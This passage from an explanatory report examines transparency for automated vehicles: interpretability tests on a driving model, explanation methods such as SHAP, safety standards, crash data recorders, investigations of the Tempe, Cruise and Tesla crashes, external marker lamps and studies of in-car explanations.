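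Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) used both steps on Alpamayo 1.5 in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*. They created pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. A probe could tell the two apart with a score of 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet 58.1 per cent of the planned paths ran into the space the obstacle occupied. In a more realistic simulation, where the model could keep revising its plan as it approached, placing a stationary vehicle ahead raised the share of runs with a frontal collision from about one in four to about four in five.

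The researchers then altered one input at a time. Removing the record of the car's recent speed changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Swapping the written reasons had the smallest effect. In another test, they turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane. The share of reasons that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the distance the car planned to travel changed by only 0.41 metres.

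A driver who read those reasons would have thought that the car was about to stop. The probe alone would also have been misleading, because the network had detected the obstacle but this information had little effect on the driving. Only probing and intervention together can distinguish a network that fails to detect an obstacle from one that detects it but doesn't stop the car. The difference matters to engineers because more training pictures of obstacles might fix the first fault but would do little for the second.

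Cercola and colleagues used their diagnosis to correct the driving without retraining the model, by adding a calculation that pushes the planned path away from the obstacle. Given the obstacle's exact position, the calculation reduced the share of paths that ran into it from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent. In new locations, using only information read from inside the model, the calculation reduced the share from 65.0 to 11.7 per cent. No saliency map achieved as much in the tests described above. But this result concerns one type of fault in one model, and the researchers had to know what they were looking for. Nobody can yet read a large driving network from end to end and list its reasons for a decision, so the challenge that the guidelines described is still open.

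### The 2026 scores and the case for explanation cards

In April 2026, Sovrano and colleagues tried to rank ten explanation methods by how well they could support the AI Act's duties to explain. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as leaving out irrelevant factors, giving similar explanations for similar cases, and being brief, then weighted the properties by what they thought each legal provision required. For explanations to people affected by a decision, SHAP got 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for simplicity, an average of 0.8. The same formula gives LIME 0.4. SHAP also came first for technical documentation and for information to the organisations that use a system.

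The marks are informed opinions, not measurements. ChatGPT proposed the first set, and the researchers revised every mark after reading the literature. They found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings, but they did not vary the marks themselves, on which the result mostly depends. They also state that a high score does not prove compliance. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which method to try first, but even the top-ranked method may not be good enough.

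Günther and colleagues are much less confident about SHAP. They argue that a SHAP value on its own may give no reliable information about how a complex model behaves. In one of their examples, a model predicts heart disease, and the SHAP values for age rise from younger to older patients. Yet one patient's predicted risk falls when only his age is increased, the opposite of what a doctor would naturally conclude from the graph for age. The graph does not show that the SHAP values for his other characteristics change at the same time.

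The braking example has the same problem on a small scale. The wet road has a Shapley value of 0.15, but drying the road would lower the score from 0.9 to 0.7, a drop of 0.2. The value is the wet road's correct share of the total, but it doesn't accurately predict how much the score would change. SHAP can therefore receive the highest possible rating for faithfulness from Sovrano and colleagues and still mislead people, because most readers want to know what would change the score.

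As a remedy, Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards, which state what conclusions a reader may draw from an explanation. In their loan example, which uses old data, the applicant learns that she could get the loan by saving 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, saving more would also work, but opening a current account or changing jobs could invalidate the advice. For SHAP, the card includes a graph with a band showing how far the prediction can move when one characteristic changes. If the band is very wide, the reader should not use the SHAP values to predict the effect of a change.

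The proposal makes the company, rather than the reader, responsible for testing the explanation, because the company has access to the model. It might also force a company to admit that its explanation is of little use. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the cards, which they designed for tables of data rather than images. For the pedestrian with the umbrella, a card would have to state how far the umbrella, the light and her position could change before the explanation stopped being true. A camera image can vary in far more ways than a loan application.

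## Documentation and data recording in vehicles

Under the guidelines, records can form part of a substitute for an explanation when a manufacturer cannot explain why its network produced an output. These records include engineers' documentation of how they built and tested the car, and data the car stores as it drives. After a crash, an investigator usually needs both the documentation, which can show whether anyone tested the emergency brake on pedestrians with umbrellas, and the stored data, which can show what score the network gave one such pedestrian on a particular evening.

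### From requirement to test

The international standard ISO 26262 covers the functional safety of road vehicles, meaning protection against harm caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who follow it start with a hazard, such as a car failing to brake for a person. From this they derive a safety goal, then requirements for the whole system, requirements for hardware and software, a detailed design and finally units of code. They then test at the same levels in reverse order, from single units to the complete car. Engineers call this the V-model, after the shape of its diagram.

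Each documented item has its own identifier, and engineers have to keep the links between items up to date because they matter most when something changes. For example, if engineers raise the braking threshold from 0.8 to 0.85, they can look up which requirement the threshold serves and which tests they have to repeat.

This method is already hard to apply to conventional cars. Fernández Llorca and Gómez cite figures of about 100 million lines of code for an expensive car and 20,000 pages of specifications for a car from 2004. They also cite an estimate from Yakindu, a brand of traceability software, that automation could increase the number of traceable items a hundredfold, from about 100,000 to 10 million. A supplier of such software stands to gain from a high estimate, but even a tenth of that increase would add a great deal of work.

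Better software might cope with more items, but trained networks cause a different problem. If engineers add 500 pictures of people with umbrellas and train the network again, every weight can change, so no link can single out the part of the network that the new pictures affected. The engineers have to repeat all their tests of the network, not just the ones with umbrellas. They may also get a different network from the same pictures, because training usually starts from random weights. Fernández Llorca and Gómez mention this randomness, and the trial and error involved in developing a model, as obstacles to reproducing it.

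Engineers can still link a version of the data set to the training settings, the resulting network and its test results. An investigator could use these links to learn that the data set contained no umbrellas. She could not conclude from this that their absence caused the score of 0.4, but she would have good reason to test that explanation first.

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which the organisation can issue faster than a full standard. It supplements ISO 26262 and defines a separate life cycle for data sets, much as ISO 26262 does for software. Engineers specify what a data set must contain, design it, check it against the specification and maintain it. They also derive safety requirements for the AI system, analyse the causes of its errors,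 monitor it in use, and set out an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

For the emergency brake, this might mean a requirement that the pictures include pedestrians whose outlines are partly covered, a check that they do, and a separate test on such pictures. This would restore part of the chain of documents, because the requirement could again be traced, though to data rather than to weights. The network itself would be no easier to interpret. The specification is voluntary and does not set a minimum number of pictures or a maximum number of errors.

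### Why vehicles keep so little

To rerun the network on the same input, an investigator would ideally have a copy of it and everything the sensors recorded before the crash. The copy is easy to keep because the manufacturer needs only one for each software version.

Automated vehicles produce so much sensor data that recording it all is a problem. Fernández Llorca and Gómez cite a 2017 estimate that a vehicle's sensors produce 3 to 40 gigabits per second, which is 1.35 to 18 terabytes an hour (the two researchers give 1.4 to 19). A driverless taxi that works ten hours a day would produce between 13.5 and 180 terabytes a day.

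Vehicles therefore record selectively. A common method is to write data to temporary memory, continuously overwrite the oldest data, and make a permanent copy only when a trigger occurs, such as a collision. The choice of trigger limits what anyone can find out later. With a collision trigger, the car saves the data from the seconds before it hits the pedestrian with the umbrella, but if she jumps aside, it soon overwrites the evidence that the network made the same mistake.

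Fernández Llorca and Gómez suggest "smart" recording, in which the vehicle saves data whenever a situation looks interesting, for example because other road users are close by. This would record many near misses, but it works less well for the most dangerous ones, because software that has failed to detect a pedestrian cannot flag the situation on the basis of her presence. A separate trigger, such as sudden braking or steering by the driver, would capture some of these. Fernández Llorca and Gómez also report that the carmakers' association OICA has identified cases in which storage should not depend on a trigger, and has proposed recording a small amount of data continuously.

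### Event data recorders and DSSADs

Most cars today have an event data recorder, often built into the module that controls the airbags. *Event Data Recorders* (2025), a proposal from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists the compulsory data from before a crash as the car's speed, the position of the throttle or accelerator, and whether the brake was on. Recorders can also store steering, seat belt use and the timing of the airbags. These data often take up only a few kilobytes in total.

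The older American rule requires five seconds of data before the crash, at two readings per second. A car at 50 km/h travels almost seven metres between readings, so a brief tap on the brake can go unrecorded. In December 2024, NHTSA raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings per second. Manufacturers objected to the cost and the timetable. The engineers' association SAE also argued that 20 seconds would capture actions unrelated to the crash and threaten drivers' privacy. NHTSA kept the figures but gave manufacturers more time. Its final rule, *Event Data Recorders* (2026), phases in the requirement over four years from September 2028.

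American law does not require manufacturers to fit these recorders, but those that do must follow the rules. NHTSA estimates that 99.5 per cent of light vehicles from model year 2021 have one. In the EU, Regulation 2019/2144 has required them in new models of cars and vans since July 2022, and in all new cars and vans since July 2024. UN Regulation 160 sets the technical details and keeps the five-second recording at two readings per second. The working group on the next version chose ten readings per second in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

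The American and EU rules also differ on who can access the data. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, data in an American recorder belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order, with exceptions such as official safety investigations. Manufacturers must also ensure that a tool for reading the data is on sale no later than 90 days after a vehicle's first sale. The EU regulation gives an injured pedestrian no right to see the data, which must be anonymous. National authorities may use them only for accident research and analysis, which includes the approval of vehicle systems.

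Event data recorders were designed for cars with human drivers. Their data can show that nobody braked, but not whether a person or a computer was in control. The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) supplies this information. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it must record the exact time whenever the automated driving system switches on or off, the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for, or a fallback begins. It also stores continuous movement and sensor data from the vehicle around triggers such as collisions.

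UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, was the first to require DSSADs, and the EU regulation also calls for recorders in automated vehicles. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted a regulation for driverless vehicles in general on 24 June 2026. That regulation, now numbered 185, also requires a DSSAD, so that safety-relevant data are "available for oversight" (UN News, 2026).

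The United States has no equivalent. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, points out that no rule requires vehicles to record how their automated driving systems operate. After a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, on which it reported in 2017, the NTSB had already asked the Department of Transportation to define such data.

| | Event data recorder | DSSAD | Manufacturer's own logs |
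|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Speed, accelerator, brakes, seat belts, airbags | Who or what was driving and when that changed; movement and sensor data around a collision | Potentially camera images, detected objects, predictions and plans |
| Trigger | A crash | Each listed event, such as switching on; collisions | Whatever the manufacturer chooses |
| Legal basis | Compulsory in new EU cars; optional in the US | UN and EU rules for automated vehicles | Mostly none |
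| Who can read it | EU authorities, for accident research; in the US, the owner and those with consent or a court order | Depends on national and regional law | The manufacturer and anyone to whom it gives the data |

A DSSAD would settle many disputes about whether the driver or the system was in control. But it might not preserve the score of 0.4 for the pedestrian with the umbrella, because a list of events and sensor readings need not include a network's intermediate results. The UN working group has begun to move toward recording such results. In February 2026 the group approved definitions for detected objects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). It had not yet agreed on whether the storage must withstand fire, and in March it was still trying to define a near miss.

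For now, anyone who wants to know what the software detected and predicted depends mostly on the manufacturer's logs. Three crashes in the United States show how much these logs can explain and what can go wrong before they reach the people who need them.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system was in control of the car, a modified Volvo, and a human operator was supposed to supervise it. Uber gave the NTSB a large set of data and, on request, a playback of what the sensors had picked up. From these, the NTSB compiled a timeline:

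| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
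| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's way |

The system had detected her more than 100 metres away. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road and treated her as stationary. If the new classification lasted, the software assumed she would travel along her lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would.

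Much of the error therefore came from a rule that engineers had chosen, which investigators could identify because they had both the log and a description of the design. They could also trace the car's behaviour in the last 1.2 seconds to design choices. By then, the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than its design allowed. In that situation, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. If a collision was still unavoidable within the braking limit after that second, the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. It was not designed to brake hard merely to soften an impact, and the car struck the woman at 39 miles per hour.

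The engineers of the emergency brake faced this trade-off between missed pedestrians and needless stops when they chose 0.8. Records of what Uber decided, and why, explained more about the death than any saliency map could have.

The timeline does not show why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, then as something else, then as a vehicle again. According to the NTSB, the software never labelled her a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Explaining the changes among the other labels would require studying the classifier. Uber could correct the worst consequence without that explanation. After the crash, it changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limit allows even if it can only reduce the speed of impact.

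Uber supplied the data about its own crash, so their reliability matters. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules had separately recorded between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact, and investigators found that the two sources agreed on the car's movement. This agreement supports Uber's data on movement but not on the classifications, which only Uber's system had recorded. The factory modules alone would have shown little more than a car that slowed slightly from about 44 miles per hour and hit something. Even with all the data, investigators could not tell whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator grabbed the wheel, because of a slight communication delay.

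Records of the operator were just as important. She told investigators that she had been attending to the system's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. A camera had filmed her looking down for most of the last six seconds, and records from a streaming service showed that a television programme had been playing on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks was among the contributing factors.

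Volvo also needed the recorded speed, position and video to simulate what its own emergency braking, which Uber's system had switched off, would have done. Across 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle, the simulated car avoided her 17 times and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour three times. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was judging its own product, so these results are probably optimistic.

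### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath. Cruise commissioned investigations by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultants Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from both investigations.

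The logs made it possible to reconstruct the crash in detail. About 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit the woman, its predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between the two, but the software did not account for that possibility. The taxi stopped tracking her continuously 2 seconds before the impact. When she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, immediate braking would still have avoided hitting her, but the taxi braked only just before it hit her.

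The software then wrongly identified the collision as a side impact. The taxi stopped and moved off again about a twentieth of a second later, because it was designed to pull over after a crash. It dragged the woman for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour, until the software reacted to a spinning wheel. One of the taxi's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The system briefly detected them but did not classify them as belonging to a person.

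Exponent could explain part of this. The taxi's own body largely hid the woman from its laser sensors at the moment of impact, which contributed to the system mistaking the collision for a side impact. Koopman's timeline dates the earlier loss of tracking but gives no cause. Outsiders have less information than Exponent did because the public version of its report is redacted. It omits details such as the direction in which the woman was moving when the Nissan struck her.

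Exponent found no hardware or software failure, and Uber's system reported none in Tempe. Koopman concludes that engineers must also look for what he calls functional insufficiencies, in which every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. A chain of documents under ISO 26262 can miss these insufficiencies, because a manufacturer can link every requirement to code and a passed test without having thought of a requirement for a person trapped under the car.

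The dispute that followed was about what Cruise told the authorities, not whether the taxi had recorded the dragging. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the vehicle within about five seconds and could see and hear what was happening.

Cruise employees met NHTSA by videoconference the next morning. Their spoken summary left out the dragging, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the form required details of what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct its account in a further report ten days after the crash.

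California's Department of Motor Vehicles made a similar complaint when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the department said the company had not disclosed the dragging when they met the morning after the crash. The department also said that the video it saw ended before the dragging, according to the commentator Dan Luu's summary of the Quinn Emanuel report. The taxi's logs could not establish what the department saw at that meeting.

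Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. But it criticised employees because they "did not verbally point out these facts" even when regulators could not see the video properly, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. Prosecutors deferred the case on condition that the company cooperates and sets up a safety compliance programme. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reporting, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

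Cruise's admission deserves more weight than the earlier finding because Cruise made it against its own interest, while the finding came from a law firm Cruise had hired. Either way, the records were good enough, and the traceability part of the guidelines would have added little. Regulators depended on the company to identify the relevant part of the recording. Requiring every crash report to include the complete recording would reduce this dependence, but only if agency staff watch all of it.

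### Benavides v. Tesla

In the third case, the manufacturer had the data but denied this for more than a year. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot only assists the driver, so McGee was still responsible for driving. When he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up, the car went past a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla.

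The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how the evidence went missing. After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packages the relevant data into a "snapshot", compresses it and sends it to the company. Tesla's system unpacks the snapshot, distributes the files across its servers and indexes them by one code for the car's Autopilot computer and another for the trip. Tesla can use these files to produce a video showing what the car's systems detected and commanded in the moments before the crash.

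The plaintiffs began asking for this material in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs. It could not find a snapshot under either code and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. After a joint inspection that October, their experts recovered the entire snapshot and discovered that the car had sent it after the crash to Tesla's servers, where it had been ever since.

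The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to delete them, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule in their favour without a trial. She refused in April 2025. She was not persuaded that Tesla had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy them, and by then the plaintiffs had all the data, well before the trial. But she found Tesla negligent and ordered it to pay the costs and fees the search had caused.

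Even if Tesla was honest, the case is worrying for traceability, because a large company with every reason to search carefully could not find its own record of a fatal crash, and the family had to hire experts to recover it five and a half years later. The guidelines call for documentation but do not require that anyone be able to retrieve it. The American rule on reading tools addresses this problem for standard event data recorders but does not cover snapshots.

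Tesla's side called the recovered data "an amazingly helpful piece of information", according to a report carried by The Spokesman-Review. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. The plaintiffs also used the log data to argue that the car's radar had picked up the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet (107 metres) away. At 62 miles per hour, that is nearly four seconds before the impact.

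In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla, which argues that the driver alone was to blame, asked for a new trial or a much smaller award (Fortune, 2025). Judge Bloom denied its motions in February 2026, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions* (2026).

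Tesla then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also filed a supporting brief and lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages.

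The same article states that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations over the crash data. This appears to be a mix-up. An earlier Electrek report shows that another judge, Michael Robinson, issued that month's order in a different lawsuit over a fatal crash. Judge Bloom found negligence.

The snapshot helped establish what the car had detected, but it could not show whether Tesla should have designed Autopilot differently or how to divide the blame between the company and the driver, McGee, who was reaching for his phone. It also could not show what McGee believed the car would do while he was not looking. To assess his beliefs, the jury had to consider other evidence, including how Tesla had marketed the system.

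## What drivers, passengers and other road users are told

McGee's expectations of Autopilot while he reached for his phone fall under communication, the third part of the transparency requirement. Identifying the system as AI matters most to people outside the car, who often cannot tell what is driving it. The person in the driver's seat has the greatest need to know the system's limits.

### Marking a car that drives itself

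A passenger in a driverless taxi can see that nobody is at the wheel, but Fernández Llorca and Gómez point out that she may still wonder whether a person is driving it remotely. They want her to find out from a voice message, sign or logo as soon as she starts using the vehicle.

People outside a car find it harder to tell whether it is driving itself, because the person in the driver's seat may not be driving. The engineers' association SAE recommends turquoise marker lamps to show that an automated driving system is in control. The lamps do not show whether the system has detected anyone or will stop.

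Mercedes-Benz uses the colour for a system that drives the car under limited conditions while the driver does something else. Nevada allows the lamps on the company's production cars from model year 2026, according to Just Auto. WapCar reports that California's permit was for testing only and initially ran for two years. Mercedes argues that the lamps will help police officers see whether a driver is allowed to look away from the road.

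UN vehicle rules do not yet require marker lamps. In October 2025, Japan's expert on the UN's lighting group wanted a regulation on them ready by mid-2026, in time for the general regulation on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *TF AVSR* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *Autonomous Vehicle Signalling Requirements* (2026) lists the questions still open in March, including whether the lamps comply with the Vienna Convention, an international treaty. The general regulation came in June 2026, but the lamp regulation was still a draft in September. That draft left open which types of vehicle the regulation should cover and how to define day and night, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

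The technical specifications of June 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), would make front and rear marker lamps compulsory. The front lamps would have an intensity of 50 to 300 candela by day and 10 to 125 candela at night. All the lamps would come on automatically, and only in fully automated mode, so drivers could not switch them on by hand to excuse looking at a phone.

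A proposal of 7 September makes side lamps optional, although France and Japan had supported lamps that all road users could see from every direction. A cyclist riding beside the vehicle might see no lamp. The reasons GlobalAutoRegs gives for the proposal are social acceptance, traffic management and enforcement, and letting emergency vehicles through, and they do not include pedestrian safety.

Turquoise lamps are a useful sign that a car is driving itself only if cars that cannot drive themselves do not have them. In *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, Smith describes finding turquoise lights on several new cars in a Chinese shopping mall, although these cars offered only driver assistance. If such cars become common, a police officer who sees a turquoise lamp and a sleeping driver will not know whether the driver should be awake. Smith had noticed hardly any of these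 cars on public roads, so regulators still have time to reserve the colour for cars that can drive themselves.

### Displays that announce what the car will do

Researchers have mostly tested external displays that convey more than a marker lamp, such as whether the car is about to stop. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) put 40 people into virtual traffic as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. In half the 18 trials, a cyan light band around the automated car pulsed when the car was giving way. The researchers did not explain the signal beforehand.

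Participants felt safer with the light band (1.62 against 0.64 on a scale from −3 to 3) and trusted the car more (3.72 against 2.97 out of 5). The effect size for both was about 0.4, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation). Mental demand fell from 10.2 to 7.8 on a 20-point scale.

Behaviour changed much less. Pedestrians did not step into the road significantly sooner or later. Drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds earlier with the light band, but cyclists entered it 1.4 seconds later, perhaps because in most situations they spent more time looking at the automated cars.

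The car stopped every time the light band pulsed, so the experiment shows that people trust a correct signal, but it doesn't show whether they would notice an incorrect one. It is also only indirect evidence about marker lamps. Under the September proposal, these lamps would have to shine steadily, so a manufacturer would need a separate display to signal that the car is giving way.

Results are less encouraging when several cars signal at once. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), Ye, Li and colleagues had 45 people aged 20 to 28 cross a virtual road with automated cars in two lanes. Some cars had no display, while others showed what the car was doing ("Braking") or an instruction to the pedestrian ("Walk"). In some trials, the cars in one lane gave way while those in the other drove on.

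Displays on cars, especially those that described the car's behaviour, distracted pedestrians and increased their mental load. Instructions misled people more often when cars in different lanes behaved differently. Typically, a car in the far lane gave way and its display drew pedestrians' attention away from the near lane, where the cars were not stopping. Pedestrians who follow a "Walk" display may therefore be safe from the car showing it but in danger from other traffic.

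Ye and colleagues counted people as misled if they spent less time looking at the other lane and waiting than was normal in comparable trials without a misleading signal. They recorded this in 22.5 per cent of cases where the near car gave way and the far one did not. A confident pedestrian might also look only briefly without being misled, so the figure is not a rate of near misses.

A survey also suggests that displays on driverless cars make some pedestrians more willing to cross immediately. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), about 80 per cent of respondents felt safer around a driverless car with a display, and 15 per cent felt less safe. The share who chose to cross immediately rose from 0.65 per cent to 8.5 per cent with a display. Crossing sooner saves time if the car stops, but pedestrians have less time to notice if the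 car is not stopping.

### Misuse and disuse

People inside the car need a realistic idea of its risks, which approval reduces but does not remove. Fernández Llorca and Gómez describe two ways a wrong impression does harm. Drivers who underestimate the risk rely on the system too much (misuse), while drivers who think the risk is too high refuse to use it (disuse). For example, a driver who switches off a good emergency brake after one needless stop loses its protection.

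Experience corrects these impressions slowly. Suppose a driver-assistance system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 kilometres on average, at random. The chance of seeing none in the first 2,000 kilometres is e⁻⁰·², or about 82 per cent. Most drivers would have seen only good driving and might start checking their messages, while an unlucky few might never use the same system again.

The information a manufacturer gives drivers at the start is therefore important. Fernández Llorca and Gómez cite a 2019 study by Li and colleagues in which early information significantly influenced how drivers perceived the risk. But everything else a buyer has heard about the car, including the name of the system, can weaken the effect of a warning in the manual.

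### California's case against Tesla

From May 2021, Tesla advertised driver assistance in California as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Its website also described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves then, and according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, they still could not in February 2026.

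The DMV brought a case against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars, and an administrative law judge heard it in July 2025. The judge concluded that the names were misleading and broke state law. Daily Dot reports that the judge called the belief that the car could drive itself wrong "both as a technological matter and as a legal matter".

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) records that on 16 December the department accepted the findings but reduced the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended.

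Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept both licences, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". Electrek (2026) described this as about as good an outcome as Tesla could have hoped for.

Tesla nevertheless went to court in February 2026 to overturn the order, saying the order "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). The company also wants the right to use both of the old names again, ArcaMax reports.

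Customers have had less success than the regulator. On 16 October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian buyers sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement on Tesla's website. The ruling did not address whether the statement was true.

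The California case shows that a regulator can enforce honest communication about a system's limits without knowing anything about its neural network. The DMV only had to compare the advertising with what the cars could do. It did not have to establish how many drivers had relied too much on the system because of its name, and the case does not show whether the new name has made drivers more careful. According to Smith, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly prohibits marketing likely to cause confusion about how far a vehicle can drive itself.

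### Saying what the car is doing and why

A name gives only a general impression, whereas an explanation during the journey can describe a particular manoeuvre. In 2015, Koo and colleagues tested such explanations in simulated driving by telling drivers what the car was doing, why it was doing it, or both. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) note in *What Did My Car Say?* that drivers drove more safely when told both, but preferred to hear only why.

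In an experiment presented at a conference in 2025, Kaufman and colleagues examined what happens when explanations are wrong. They showed 232 people short videos of simulated journeys, each in three versions with identical driving but different explanations. In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian. The accurate explanation was that it was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. The second was that it was braking because of a cyclist, which was the right action but the wrong reason. The third was that it was merging right because of a cyclist, which was wrong on both counts.

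| Average rating | Accurate explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Participants thought the car drove worse when it explained its driving incorrectly, even though the driving itself was the same. After allowing for differences between people and scenes, the researchers estimated that a wrong reason reduced confidence in the driving by 1.46 points, and a wrong action and reason together by 2.29. Among explanations with a wrong action, confidence was a further 0.45 points lower if the announced manoeuvre would have caused an accident.

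This reaction is more sensible than it first appears. If an explanation faithfully reports what the software perceived, calling a pedestrian a cyclist reveals an error in perception, and misclassification contributed to a death in the Tempe crash. But if a separate program writes the explanation, the mistake may have nothing to do with the driving. A passenger cannot tell these cases apart, and the experiment gave participants no way to do so.

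Because every version included an explanation, the results do not show whether accurate explanations are better than none. The participants could also see the pedestrian. People are much less likely to notice an error that fits what they can see, and Kaufman and colleagues cite a study in which non-experts tended to believe a system's wrong explanations. Trust in a car could therefore rise if a manufacturer improved its explanations without changing the driving.

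### When to speak and when to stay silent

A car that explains every manoeuvre will soon annoy its passengers. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) compared two approaches to announcing events with 41 people aged 19 to 30, who sat in the passenger seat of a virtual automated car. Each person experienced both approaches in every situation, watching the road during some events and using a phone during others. In one approach, a voice announced every event immediately. In the other, it announced an approaching emergency vehicle immediately, delayed news such as a later arrival time by 20 seconds, and did not mention a pedestrian the passenger could already see.

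| Average rating (1–7) | Always at once | Selective | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt interrupted | 3.71 | 2.14 | −1.07 |
| Communication was appropriate | 4.50 | 5.09 | 0.38 |
| Communication was useful | 4.51 | 3.71 | −1.17 |
| Trusted the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 | 0.01 |

The effect size here is the average difference between a person's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Selective communication was therefore much less intrusive but also much less useful, and it made no difference to trust.

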